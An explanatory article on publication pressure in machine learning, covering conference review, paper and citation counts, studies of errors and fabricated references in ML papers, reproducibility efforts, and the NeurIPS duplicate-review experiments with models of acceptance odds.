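# Publication pressure in machine learning and proposals to slow the field down

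## How paper and citation counts came to decide careers in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the three that matter most are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Neighbouring areas have their own, such as CVPR for computer vision, ACL for language, and AAAI and IJCAI for artificial intelligence in general. Whether a researcher gets a doctoral place, a job or a promotion depends heavily on how many papers they have published at these conferences and how often other papers cite them. Many in the field think this harms both the research and the researchers. Some have tried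 or proposed to change it by limiting how much one author may submit, moving review to journals, or pledging to publish less.

### From deadline to decision

A conference reviews all its submissions in one batch, on a fixed calendar. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR set a deadline of 16 September 2026 for papers of at most nine pages, not counting references and appendices. Review is double-blind, so authors leave their names off the paper and are not told who reviewed it. ICLR scheduled the reviews for release on 29 October, followed by two weeks for authors to respond and revise. The reviewers then confer in private with an area chair, the more senior researcher in charge of the paper. Decisions are due on 9 December, twelve weeks after the deadline. ICML's 2026 timetable for reviewers ran from 28 January to 30 April, about thirteen weeks.

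Papers commonly get three reviews, and three is the rule at the ACL conferences, according to Reiter's July 2026 blog post *What is the purpose of ACL conferences?* For its 2026 meeting, ICML aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers and four weeks to read them. On the review form, reviewers score each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness (whether the proofs or experiments support the claims), presentation, significance and originality, then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6.

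Reviewers' scores do not alone decide which papers are accepted. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that area chairs often fought for papers the reviewers disliked, and often won. Sometimes a paper with high scores was rejected because an area chair found a serious flaw that the reviewers had missed. That year the main track received 21,575 papers and had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs, or about 13 papers for each area chair and 108 for each senior area chair. The conference accepted 5,290 papers, or 24.5%. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661, about 27%.

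Roughly three in four papers are rejected, and most of them can be resubmitted immediately. ICML's 2026 deadline fell after ICLR announced its decisions, so authors rejected by ICLR could submit to ICML right away. They have reason to try again because the decision depends partly on which reviewers a paper happens to get.

Because conferences need so many unpaid reviews, they have made reviewing a condition of submitting, an arrangement called reciprocal reviewing. ICLR requires each submission to have at least one author who has registered to review three or more papers and has had at least one paper accepted at a venue on the conference's list. Anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six papers. ICLR exempts teams in which nobody qualifies, though it now limits how many such papers an author may submit. Under ICML's 2026 rules, authors had to nominate a qualified reviewer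 for each paper, and a reviewer who neglected the duty risked desk rejection (rejection without a full review) of all their own papers. From October 2026, ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system that ACL's conferences share, guarantees a review only to submissions that bring a qualified volunteer, who must also vouch that the paper is ready. As a side effect, an accepted paper is now worth slightly more to its author, because it helps them qualify as the reviewer that other people's submissions need.

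### Journals, conferences and preprints

Most sciences review and publish papers mainly through journals. Authors can submit at any time, an editor looks for reviewers, and the paper may go back and forth several times before a decision. Computer science, the parent discipline of machine learning, came to rely on conferences instead, and its rules for promotion followed. In 1999 the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories in North America, issued a memo on tenure (the permanent post that a university grants or refuses a professor after some years) that endorsed conferences as the main place to publish. In passages quoted by Computational Complexity (2009), a blog on theoretical computer science, the association argued that conference papers reached print in seven months, compared with one to two years for journal articles, and received four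 or five evaluations rather than two or three. Conferences also let authors present their work to their peers. The association conceded that conferences impose page limits and leave little time for polishing.

According to *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination*, a 2011 opinion article in Communications of the ACM by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and David Parkes, journals and conferences serve two purposes, certifying papers as competent work and bringing them to people's attention. In computer science, the leading conferences served both.

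Preprints, which authors post publicly without waiting for review, usually on the server arXiv, took over much of the conferences' job of distributing papers. ICLR and ICML both allow preprints before and during review, so specialists may have read a paper, built on it and cited it months before a conference accepts it. Besides the meeting itself, conferences still offer certification. Halpern and Parkes expected this, arguing that if every paper sits in one public archive, making a paper stand out matters more, and certification is among the best ways to do it. They wanted journals to take over the certifying, because a journal can work without deadlines and check results carefully.

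In machine learning the conferences kept it. Journals that take submissions all year do exist, notably the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), and NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 of their papers and those of a statistics journal a place at its meeting: 64 from TMLR, 16 from JMLR and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. The conference's own main track had accepted 5,290 papers the year before. (The 88 are only the journal papers on that year's programme, so the comparison makes the journals look smaller than they are, but the gap is very wide.)

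In explaining their submission policies for 2027, the organisers of ICLR list separating signal from noise as the first purpose of publication, since nobody can read everything. They say publication also helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power. A paper's real importance often takes years to show, they note, and publication gives those institutions a basis for decisions in the meantime.

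### Who counts, and what they count

The crudest measure is the paper count, the number of papers a researcher has had accepted, usually at the major conferences. The citation count is the number of times other papers refer to that researcher's work. The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, combines the two. It is the largest number h such that h of the researcher's papers have at least h citations each. A researcher whose five papers have 50, 18, 6, 4 and 1 citations has a citation count of 79 and an h-index of 4, because four of the papers have at least four citations each but there are not five with at least five. A researcher with two papers, one with 900 citations and one with 3, has a citation count of 903 but an h-index of 2. The h-index can never exceed the number of papers, however good they are, so it favours people who publish steadily.

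These numbers matter at nearly every step of a career. Reiter writes that many people hear they need "N papers in good venues" to start a PhD, finish it, get a job and win promotion. Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues write in *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning*, a report of discussions at a 2019 NeurIPS workshop, that the number of accepted papers determines whether professors get tenure, when students graduate and what jobs they can find. Staff at industrial laboratories get credit on the same basis. Lockwood (2021), in *In Defense of the Paper*, adds research funding to the list and estimates that the field expects its members to publish at about five major conferences a year.

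Citation counts can also affect whether a foreign researcher is able to live in the United States. The country offers permanent residence to people of "extraordinary ability" through a category called EB-1A, and an applicant has to meet at least three of ten criteria. None of the ten mentions citations, but according to National Law Review, they support two of the criteria that applicants use most: having written scholarly articles, and having made original contributions that others in the field built on.

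Most of this evidence is testimony. Reiter, Lockwood and the workshop's participants report what people in the field tell each other, and none of them surveyed admissions or hiring committees to find out how many apply a threshold or what it is. But the testimony comes from people in different positions and different years, and the ICLR organisers, who decide which papers their conference accepts, describe acceptances being used in the same way. It seems safe to believe that counts matter a great deal, but saying they "determine" tenure is probably too strong, because committees also read letters of recommendation and research statements.

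Hermenegildo (2012), in *Conferences vs. Journals in CS, what to do?*, blamed the reliance on counts on a habit of evaluating researchers often and mechanically, rather than seldom and "by actually reading papers". The volume of work has since made reading harder. If 300 people apply for a post and the committee spends an hour on each of two papers per applicant, it must read for 600 hours, often outside its members' expertise. Counting takes little time and relies on the judgement of reviewers who did read the work. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same explanation, that the field has grown so broad and its output so large that some peers may be unable to evaluate a colleague's work fully.

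Their guidance, published by the Computing Research Association, recommends that evaluators put quality and impact ahead of quantity. *CRA Best Practice Memos* summarises a 2015 memo in which the association gave the same advice, drawing on interviews with more than 75 heads of academic and industrial units. The memo advised judging job candidates on their best one or two publications and tenure cases on the most important three to five. The need to repeat the advice ten years later suggests that committees had not widely adopted it. Competition for posts has meanwhile grown. Amato and colleagues report that 33% of new assistant professors in 2024 had first held a postdoctoral position, up from 15% in 2018, and they attribute this partly to a shortage of faculty jobs. A postdoc also gives candidates more years to publish, and other applicants have to compete with their longer publication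 lists.

### What rewarding the count may do

Critics claim that rewarding paper and citation counts lowers the quality of research and harms researchers.

The reasoning behind the first goes back to Goodhart's law, which Lockwood quotes in its usual form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lockwood applies it to benchmark scores, where the need to beat the best published result tempts researchers to adjust settings until something wins and then supply a theory. The law applies equally well to paper counts. As long as nothing depends on the count, it is some evidence of ability and effort, because able people who work hard tend to finish more good papers. Once a job depends on it, people look for ways to raise the count that are easier than doing better research. These methods work, so the count comes to reflect, in part, who was most willing to use them.

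The standard example is splitting one result into several papers, which academics call salami publication. They call the smallest piece of work that a venue will accept the minimum publishable unit. Lockwood asks why anyone would publish one strong paper at NeurIPS when the same work could yield a weaker paper there and another at AAAI. Suppose that 30 later papers will draw on a newcomer's result. If the newcomer publishes it whole, they get one paper, 30 citations and an h-index of 1. If they publish it in three parts and all 30 later papers cite each part, they get three papers, 90 citations and an h-index of 3. The split adds no knowledge, but the conferences have to find nine reviews instead of three.

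Some authors split their work because it won't fit in nine pages, rather than to gain an extra paper. Mandrioli, a computer scientist at the Politecnico di Milano, blames tight page limits for pushing authors towards "ε-papers", small advances that are easier to publish than finished long-term work. To guard against the more obvious cases of needless splitting, ICML tells authors to cite their own overlapping submissions and attach anonymous copies, so that reviewers can see how much each paper adds. Splitting is one of the milder responses to being judged by counts. Amato and colleagues suggest that counting may have contributed to journals that nobody reads, to plagiarism and to rings of reviewers who favour one another's papers.

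In these discussions, the claim that publication pressure harms researchers rests more on experience than on data. Sodhani and colleagues write that reliance on the number of papers affects the mental wellbeing of students and practitioners, and that a sense of constant competition can make the culture "fearful and toxic". They add that people under this pressure submit unfinished papers, which burdens reviewers and makes their reviews worse. This sequence is plausible, but it comes from their account of a workshop discussion, which they say was not meant as a thorough analysis.

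The field's rapid growth over the same period complicates both claims. Growth alone would bring in inexperienced reviewers and crowd the job market, even if no committee ever counted a paper. To blame counting, one would want to see the damage where people chase counts, not merely where there are many people. The cause also matters in practice, because committees could repair the damage by reading papers instead of counting them if counting is at fault, but not if crowding is.

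There are also good reasons to count papers. Anyone can check a publication list. In principle, reviewers judge each paper without knowing who wrote it, and ICML says its double-blind policy exists to reduce the bias that comes from knowing. A student at a little-known university, whose supervisor no hiring committee has heard of, can submit on the same terms as a student at Stanford. Writing up a finding is also about the lowest barrier to publication one could set, as Lockwood argues in defending the paper against more elaborate formats. Without counts, a committee in a hurry would probably rely on letters of recommendation and the names of universities, which favour people with famous supervisors far more openly. Even under the 2015 memo, committees would read a candidate's one or two best papers alongside the letters.

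The signal may not be fair in practice. Reviewers may have already seen a preprint with the authors' names on it, which ICML admits it cannot prevent. Deep learning experiments take computing power that many universities lack. Paper counts also usually credit every co-author with a whole paper, so a student in a large, well-connected group can reach a total that someone working alone cannot match.

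## The 2018 critique of machine learning scholarship and later counts of errors

Complaints about the quality of machine learning papers are older than the recent surge in submissions. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) is an early and detailed example, written for a debate workshop at ICML by Jacob Steinhardt and Zachary Lipton, who later proposed a moratorium in 2020. They describe four bad habits and suggest some causes, but did not count how often the habits occurred. Other researchers have since counted mistakes, invented references and results that fail to replicate.

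### Four bad habits

The first habit is presenting speculation as explanation. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a neural network to make it easier to train. They attributed the benefit to reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of those signals during training. They never specified how to measure the change, so nobody could test the explanation properly. Another paper from 2015 already called the explanation well known, but later work suggests it may be wrong.

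Authors also fail to identify where their gains come from. They propose several changes at once and report a better score without an ablation study, which removes the changes one at a time to see which of them matter. In 2018 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom retested improvements in language modelling that earlier papers had credited to new network designs. When they tuned every design with equal care, the LSTM, which had hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

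Lipton and Steinhardt borrow the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer for mathematics that impresses more than it clarifies. The paper that introduced Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks, included a theorem about convex problems, although the paper was mainly about non-convex ones. The proof later turned out to be wrong. Adam worked well anyway, which suggests its success didn't depend on the theorem. Lipton recalls an experienced postdoc advising that a paper needed more equations because reviewers take them as a sign of depth.

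The last habit is misusing language, as when Andre Esteva and colleagues reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer in 2017. Their program had a low error rate on test images similar to its training images, whereas a dermatologist has to deal with whatever patients bring in.

Lipton and Steinhardt call the causes uncertain and say they wrote to start a discussion, not to give a balanced view. They took their examples from their own papers and those of established researchers to avoid singling out students, so the examples can't show how common the habits are. They suspect that the habits are spreading because strong results excuse weak arguments, because the field has grown quickly and experienced reviewers are scarce, and because incentives are misaligned. They discuss incentives from reviewers, journalists and investors, but mention measures based on publications and citations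 only in passing. The article is therefore thin evidence that paper counts damage research. It does make a good case that authors write what they think will get past reviewers, and they have more reason to do so the more their careers depend on acceptances.

Lipton and Steinhardt also report that readers of their drafts objected that the field might progress more quickly with a faster, messier literature. The 2012 ImageNet image-recognition paper that made deep learning famous combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary. Waiting for the ablations would probably not have been worth the delay. Lipton and Steinhardt accept this, but reply that in many cases meeting their standards takes only a few more days of experiments and more careful writing.

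### Counting mistakes with a language model

Needless theorems are hard to count because people disagree about which ones are needless. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) instead counted mistakes that can be checked against a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs and tables that contradict the text. They randomly sampled 2,500 published papers: 1,600 from ICLR (2018 to 2025), 500 from NeurIPS (2021 to 2025) and 400 from the journal TMLR (2022 to 2025). The language model GPT-5 looked for mistakes, then made a second pass to remove false alarms and mark mistakes that might change a result or mislead a reader.

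The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The average rose from 3.8 to 5.9 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, and from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025. Most of the mistakes were minor. For example, one robotics paper gave 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. But in a 2020 paper on optimal control, a single invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. The share of papers with at least one flag that the model classified as potentially substantive ranged from 24% at ICLR to 36% at TMLR.

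The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them. If both rates held for all the papers, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60). This estimate is very rough because all 60 papers came from the group with a potentially substantive flag, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

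False alarms are unlikely to explain all of the rise at NeurIPS. If the real number of mistakes had stayed flat from 2021 to 2025, the share of correct flags would have had to fall from 83% to about 54%. The researchers did not report that share by year, so a smaller drop could still explain part of the increase.

Counts like these also depend heavily on the tool. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several models and commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

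### References to papers that do not exist

Language models asked for citations often make some up. A made-up reference shows that the authors never opened the work they cite, even though it doesn't make the paper's results wrong. Made-up references are also easier to confirm than mistakes in a proof.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked all 17,842 papers from three leading language conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Software compared the titles of cited papers with public databases and flagged 2,950 papers that cited a title it could not match. The researchers checked the suspect references by hand and confirmed at least one invented reference in 295 papers. The other nine-tenths of flagged papers were false alarms, mostly caused by garbled text extraction and imperfect matching. Confirmed cases rose from 20 papers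 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). These counts are minimums, because the search covered mainly references to ACL venues and arXiv, and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

Estimates of fabricated citations at NeurIPS 2025 vary. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports them in at least 53 accepted papers, about 1%. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites an automated check by Russinovich and colleagues that found two or more likely fabrications in roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference. It also warns that such checkers can mistake a real but poorly indexed reference for a fake. Checkers can miss fakes too. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a second audit of 50 AI survey papers, found 13 fabricated references, all in four papers. The first audit had failed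 to extract any references from three of those four.

Authors can pick up invented references from a search engine as well as directly from a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent ACL paper listed in Google Scholar, where an author could have copied it in good faith. They recommend automatic checks before submission and oppose penalising authors over a few bad references.

### Repeating the experiments

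In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the research site alphaXiv invited people to test the main claims of ICML 2026 papers with coding agents, AI programs that write and run code. Over 19 days, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers, about a third of those accepted. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports that an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers examined and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. The judge counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

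Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the supposed falsifications did not survive review, so the 23% figure is not a failure rate. Many other tests were inconclusive because code or data was missing or the participants had the resources for only a small version of the experiment. The contest also rewarded volume. A user who had rebuilt the leaderboard from public files wrote in a reply to the runner-up, ProCreations, that the leader had filed 363 reports. That is 19 a day, which leaves little time to check each one, even with agents doing the work.

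*ReproBridge* (2026), a smaller and more careful test, gave better results. It started from 742 papers that ICML had selected as spotlights, of which 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. In a random sample of 50, 36 were usable, and 70.3% of the 1,463 reported results it tried to reproduce were numerically compatible. Some of the rest failed because the code would not run or needed too much computing power. These were highlighted papers with public code, so the figure for ordinary papers may well be lower.

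Even where code exists, it may not match the paper. For *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues sampled 100 experimental papers and could retrieve code for 87. They used an AI agent to compare the code with the papers' claims. The agent reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between the method described and the method implemented. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 10% incorrect or trivial.

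None of this shows whether replication has got worse. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) summarises an earlier effort that replicated 63.5% of papers, counting a paper as a success if at least 75% of its claims held up. That figure can't be compared with the 70.3%, which is a share of individual numbers rather than papers. Lipton and Steinhardt thought that standards of reproducibility had improved greatly in the decade before 2018.

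### Haste, newcomers, longer papers or AI tools

Publication pressure would presumably cause errors through haste, since a student who needs three papers for a thesis has less time to check each one. But mistakes could also have become more common because the field has more beginners, papers have grown longer, or authors use AI to write them.

The easiest explanation to test is that papers got longer. NeurIPS began requiring authors to put appendices in the main file in 2024, so Bianchi and colleagues' checker had more text to search in later papers. When they reran it on just the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, mistakes still increased. Longer reference lists don't explain the rise in invented references either. At EMNLP, the average list stayed at about 43 entries between 2024 and 2025, while the share of papers with a confirmed invented reference rose from 0.37% to 3.70%.

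The evidence points strongly to AI tools as the source of invented references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, mostly preprints, in four collections across the sciences. Some real references always fail to match a database, and a few untraceable ones predate chatbots. *GhostCite* (2026), for example, found one in a 2022 security paper. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the rate of unmatched references exceeded its earlier level. The rate was fairly stable from 2020 until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the excess on arXiv was 0.39% of references. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

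Machine learning had been growing fast and rewarding paper counts for years before that. Medicine, which relies on journals instead of conference deadlines, shows the same rise. A study by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

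Inexperience probably contributes, but its effect is hard to separate from that of AI use. On arXiv, the senior authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than their counterparts on comparable papers. Small teams also had higher rates. Newcomers may invent more references because they know the literature less well or because they use AI more. Separating these explanations would require comparing newcomers and experienced authors who use AI equally. Bianchi and colleagues' count does not allow this comparison either, because they do not break down the mistakes they counted by authors' experience or signs of AI writing.

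TMLR has no submission deadlines, so if deadlines were the main cause of mistakes, its papers should have noticeably fewer. In 2025 they averaged 5.5 mistakes per paper, compared with 5.2 at ICLR and 5.9 at NeurIPS. This is evidence against deadlines as the main cause, but it is not decisive, because TMLR papers may differ in length or subject, and people can rush because of a job search even without a conference deadline.

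*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) gives more direct signs of haste. It lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that contain unfinished results. One was submitted with a note describing its numbers as "predicted placeholders" that "must be replaced by measured results before submission". Shah cautions that such notes do not establish whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to deceive. The notes also don't show whether this happened less often in earlier years.

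Another result from Zhao and colleagues comes closest to linking errors with output. By 2025, researchers who cited nonexistent papers had nearly caught up with their peers in number of papers published, and their output on arXiv had grown 1.93 times as much. This is consistent with career pressure motivating researchers to write more papers and AI making it easier to do so, but people with no career at stake might also write more once writing became easier. To test the effect of pressure, researchers would need to compare people whose jobs depend on paper counts to different degrees, and none of these studies does.

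The growth in the number of papers would also expose readers to far more mistakes even if each paper were written as carefully as before. Submissions to ICLR rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, while flagged mistakes per published paper rose by only 27% between 2018 and 2025.

### Rewarding corrections

Someone who finds a mistake in a published paper has little to gain from writing it up, since reviewers value novelty. Lipton and Steinhardt wanted conferences to make room for critical writing. In a 2025 position paper, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proposed that machine learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own review principles. They included a sample submission that challenged a paper ICLR had selected for a talk that year.

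Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR in 2018, inviting researchers to repeat published experiments and report the results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the challenge would become an official track of the 2026 conference, and that a careful failure to reproduce a result would be as valuable as a confirmation. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that a study first pass review at TMLR and concern work published since 2025. Accepted authors present at the conference, but their papers count as TMLR publications, not as part of the NeurIPS proceedings.

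The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) accepted 16 papers for presentation in Sydney on 10 December. These can cover only a tiny share of the literature, since NeurIPS alone accepts thousands of papers a year. The 2019 challenge received 173 submissions, when NeurIPS had accepted 1,427 papers, but it was open to submissions that had not first been accepted by a journal.

The track rewards checking with a publication, which is probably necessary to attract people whose careers depend on publishing. It therefore adds slightly to the number of papers, and the call sets no consequences for authors whose results fail to replicate. Checking papers before submission would avoid adding to the literature. Bianchi and colleagues' tool costs less than $0.50 per paper, and 76% of the fixes it suggested for confirmed mistakes were correct. Public checking can also lead to corrections without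 a formal track. After the ICML reproduction contest, the organisers contacted authors, who confirmed several of the problems and began to correct them.

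## The NeurIPS duplicate-review experiments and the reward for submitting more

Reviewers miss many mistakes, and they also disagree about which papers to accept. NeurIPS has measured this disagreement twice by giving the same papers to two separate committees. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. An author who knows this has a reason to write more papers and to keep resubmitting rejected ones.

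### One set of papers, two committees

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers into two groups, which judged those papers separately. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when NeurIPS received more than five times as many papers, and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The organisers told neither committee in 2021 which papers were duplicates, although the area chairs had known in 2014.

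| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected from drawing lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by much. Most of the decisions they agreed on were rejections, and such agreement is likely even by chance when roughly three in four papers are rejected.

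The 2014 figure for accepted papers is imprecise because each committee accepted only about 40 of the duplicates. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the papers the first had accepted. The larger sample in 2021 makes a figure near half much more credible. The 2021 result also counts against the common complaint that growth had made reviewing more arbitrary, since the conference had grown fivefold without becoming visibly less consistent.

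The fall in disagreement from 26% to 23% is probably not an improvement. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, points out that the 2021 total includes 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Those papers could not count as disagreements, and without them the 2021 rate is 26.6%.

Discussion did little to increase agreement between the committees. In 2021, their average scores correlated at 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had conferred. Some authors put more effort into defending the copy with the better scores, which may have distorted the comparison. For 50 papers, authors commented only on that copy, but just two of those papers were accepted, so they account for few of the 203 disagreements.

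### Review scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly and still choose badly, for example if both favoured papers with long reference lists. To check whether reviewers had picked the right papers in 2014, they looked up how many citations each paper had seven years later.

Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no detectable correlation between review scores and citations (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a weak but detectable correlation of 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

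This doesn't show that reviewers' judgements are worthless. Accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to find, and citations are only a rough guide to a paper's value. ICLR's scores also tracked citations better a few years later. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.58 for 2017 and 0.47 for 2020, though those papers had much less time to collect citations.

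Among the papers accepted in 2014, reviewers' confidence in their reviews was the best predictor of citations (correlation 0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect the reason is clear writing, which makes reviewers surer of their judgement and a paper easier to cite.

### What another paper is worth

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) uses the experiments to estimate a paper's chance of acceptance. In its model, each paper has a quality drawn from a bell curve, and each review score is that quality plus a random error. The conference averages three review scores per paper and accepts the top 24.5%, NeurIPS's 2025 acceptance rate.

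For acceptances, the model's only remaining free parameter is the size of the error. If v is the variance of a single review's error divided by the variance of paper quality, the average scores from two committees of three reviewers should correlate at 1 ÷ (1 + v/3). The correlation observed in 2014 was 0.55, which gives v = 2.45, so a single review contains about two and a half times as much noise as signal. The model then predicts that a second committee would accept 50.5% of the papers the first one accepted. This is close to the result of both experiments, although the researchers did not tune the model to match it.

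Cortes and Lawrence had made a more favourable estimate from the individual scores. After correcting for reviewers who mark everything high or low, they attributed about half of the variation to quality that reviewers agree on and half to personal opinion. Their simulation based on this split predicted that a second committee would keep about 63% of the accepted papers. That is within the 2014 experiment's margin of error but well above the share the 2021 committees kept.

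The first column of figures below gives the chances that Arbuzov and colleagues computed. The other two follow by arithmetic. One is for authors who send a rejected paper to up to three similar venues, with independent results, and the other is for reviewers who make no errors.

| Paper's rank by quality | One submission | Up to three venues | One submission, error-free review |
|---|---|---|---|
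| Top 0.5% | 98% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 0.5–3% | 90% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 3–10% | 74% | 98% | 100% |
| 10–25% | 51% | 88% | 97% |
| 25–50% | 26% | 59% | 0% |
| Bottom half | 5% | 14% | 0% |

"Quality" in this model means whatever independent reviewers would agree on. If they all overrate fashionable topics, then being fashionable counts as quality.

Suppose a student can spend a year either on one paper that ranks in the top 3 to 10% or on two that rank in the top 10 to 25%. The expected number of acceptances is 0.74 for the single paper and 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 for the pair. Even a student who needs only one acceptance does no worse by writing two papers. If the two decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.49², or 76%, compared with 74% for the single paper.

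Two papers would beat one in this example even without noise. With error-free review the pair would do even better, earning 1.93 acceptances against 1, since almost every paper in the top quarter would get in. Counting acceptances rewards authors for how often they clear the bar, regardless of the margin. Noise gives them some reason to aim well above the bar, because a better paper is less likely to be rejected by bad luck.

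Noise adds a reward for submitting papers below the acceptance threshold. With error-free review, a paper in the 25 to 50% band would have no chance, so its author would have to improve it or drop it. With real reviewers it gets in about a quarter of the time, so two such papers yield as many expected acceptances (0.52) as one from the 10 to 25% band. The reward is much smaller for weaker papers. An author would need about 15 papers from the bottom half to match one from the top 3 to 10%, which isn't worthwhile unless weak papers take very little effort to write.

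Noise also makes short publication lists unreliable. If many students each submit three papers from the 10 to 25% band, about 12% of them will get nothing accepted and 13% will get all three in, even though their work is equally good. For this reason, Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging researchers by their number of papers at top conferences, especially early in a career. As long as employers judge them this way, students can protect themselves by submitting more papers, so that one or two unlucky decisions matter less.

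Authors can't choose their paper's rank so precisely, and they tend to overestimate it. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that when the organisers of NeurIPS 2021 asked authors to predict their chances of acceptance, the median answer was about 70%, while roughly 26% of papers got in that year. Authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. This overconfidence would lead people to submit more than the true odds justify.

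Even an author with realistic expectations may find it worthwhile to submit a paper that will probably be rejected. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) presents a model of journ
submissions in which authors submit whenever the chance of acceptance times its value exceeds the burden of submitting. At a 5% chance, acceptance has to be worth more than 20 times that burden. Once a paper exists, the burden of submitting it to a conference is mostly a wait of about three months, so this condition is easy to meet for someone whose job depends on an acceptance.

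Bergstrom and Gross argue that inaccurate reviewing can make itself worse. It encourages more authors to submit in the hope of getting in, the extra submissions overload the good reviewers, and reviewing becomes even less accurate. Their argument is theoretical, and the NeurIPS experiments do not support it for 2014 to 2021, when submissions multiplied but reviewing stayed about as consistent.

### Trying again after a rejection

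Rejected papers often appear elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to other venues. AAAI published 72 of them, more than any other venue, and its deadline was six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions.

If a paper has the same chance a at every venue and the decisions are independent, its chance of getting in within three tries is 1 − (1 − a)³. This is 1 − 0.49³, or about 88%, for a paper in the 10 to 25% band, and 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, for one from the bottom half. Resubmission shrinks the advantage of a paper from the top 3 to 10% over one from the next band. Their chances are 74% and 51% on one try, but 98% and 88% within three. The expected number of acceptances is then 1.76 for the student's two lesser papers and 0.98 for the single better one.

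The three-venue figures assume independence, which probably doesn't hold exactly. They are also slightly too high because they use the average chance of acceptance in each band. For instance, if half the papers in the bottom half had a 10% chance at each venue and the rest had none, 13.6% would get in within three tries instead of 14.3%.

An author who doesn't know where their paper ranks has reason to expect a lower chance of acceptance on the next try after a rejection. The 2021 experiment shows how much lower, if we treat the second committee as a second try. Each committee accepted about 23% of the papers, but of the papers that one committee did not accept, the other accepted only 15%. If every paper had had the same 23% chance with each committee, at least one committee would have accepted 40% of them. The actual figure was 34%.

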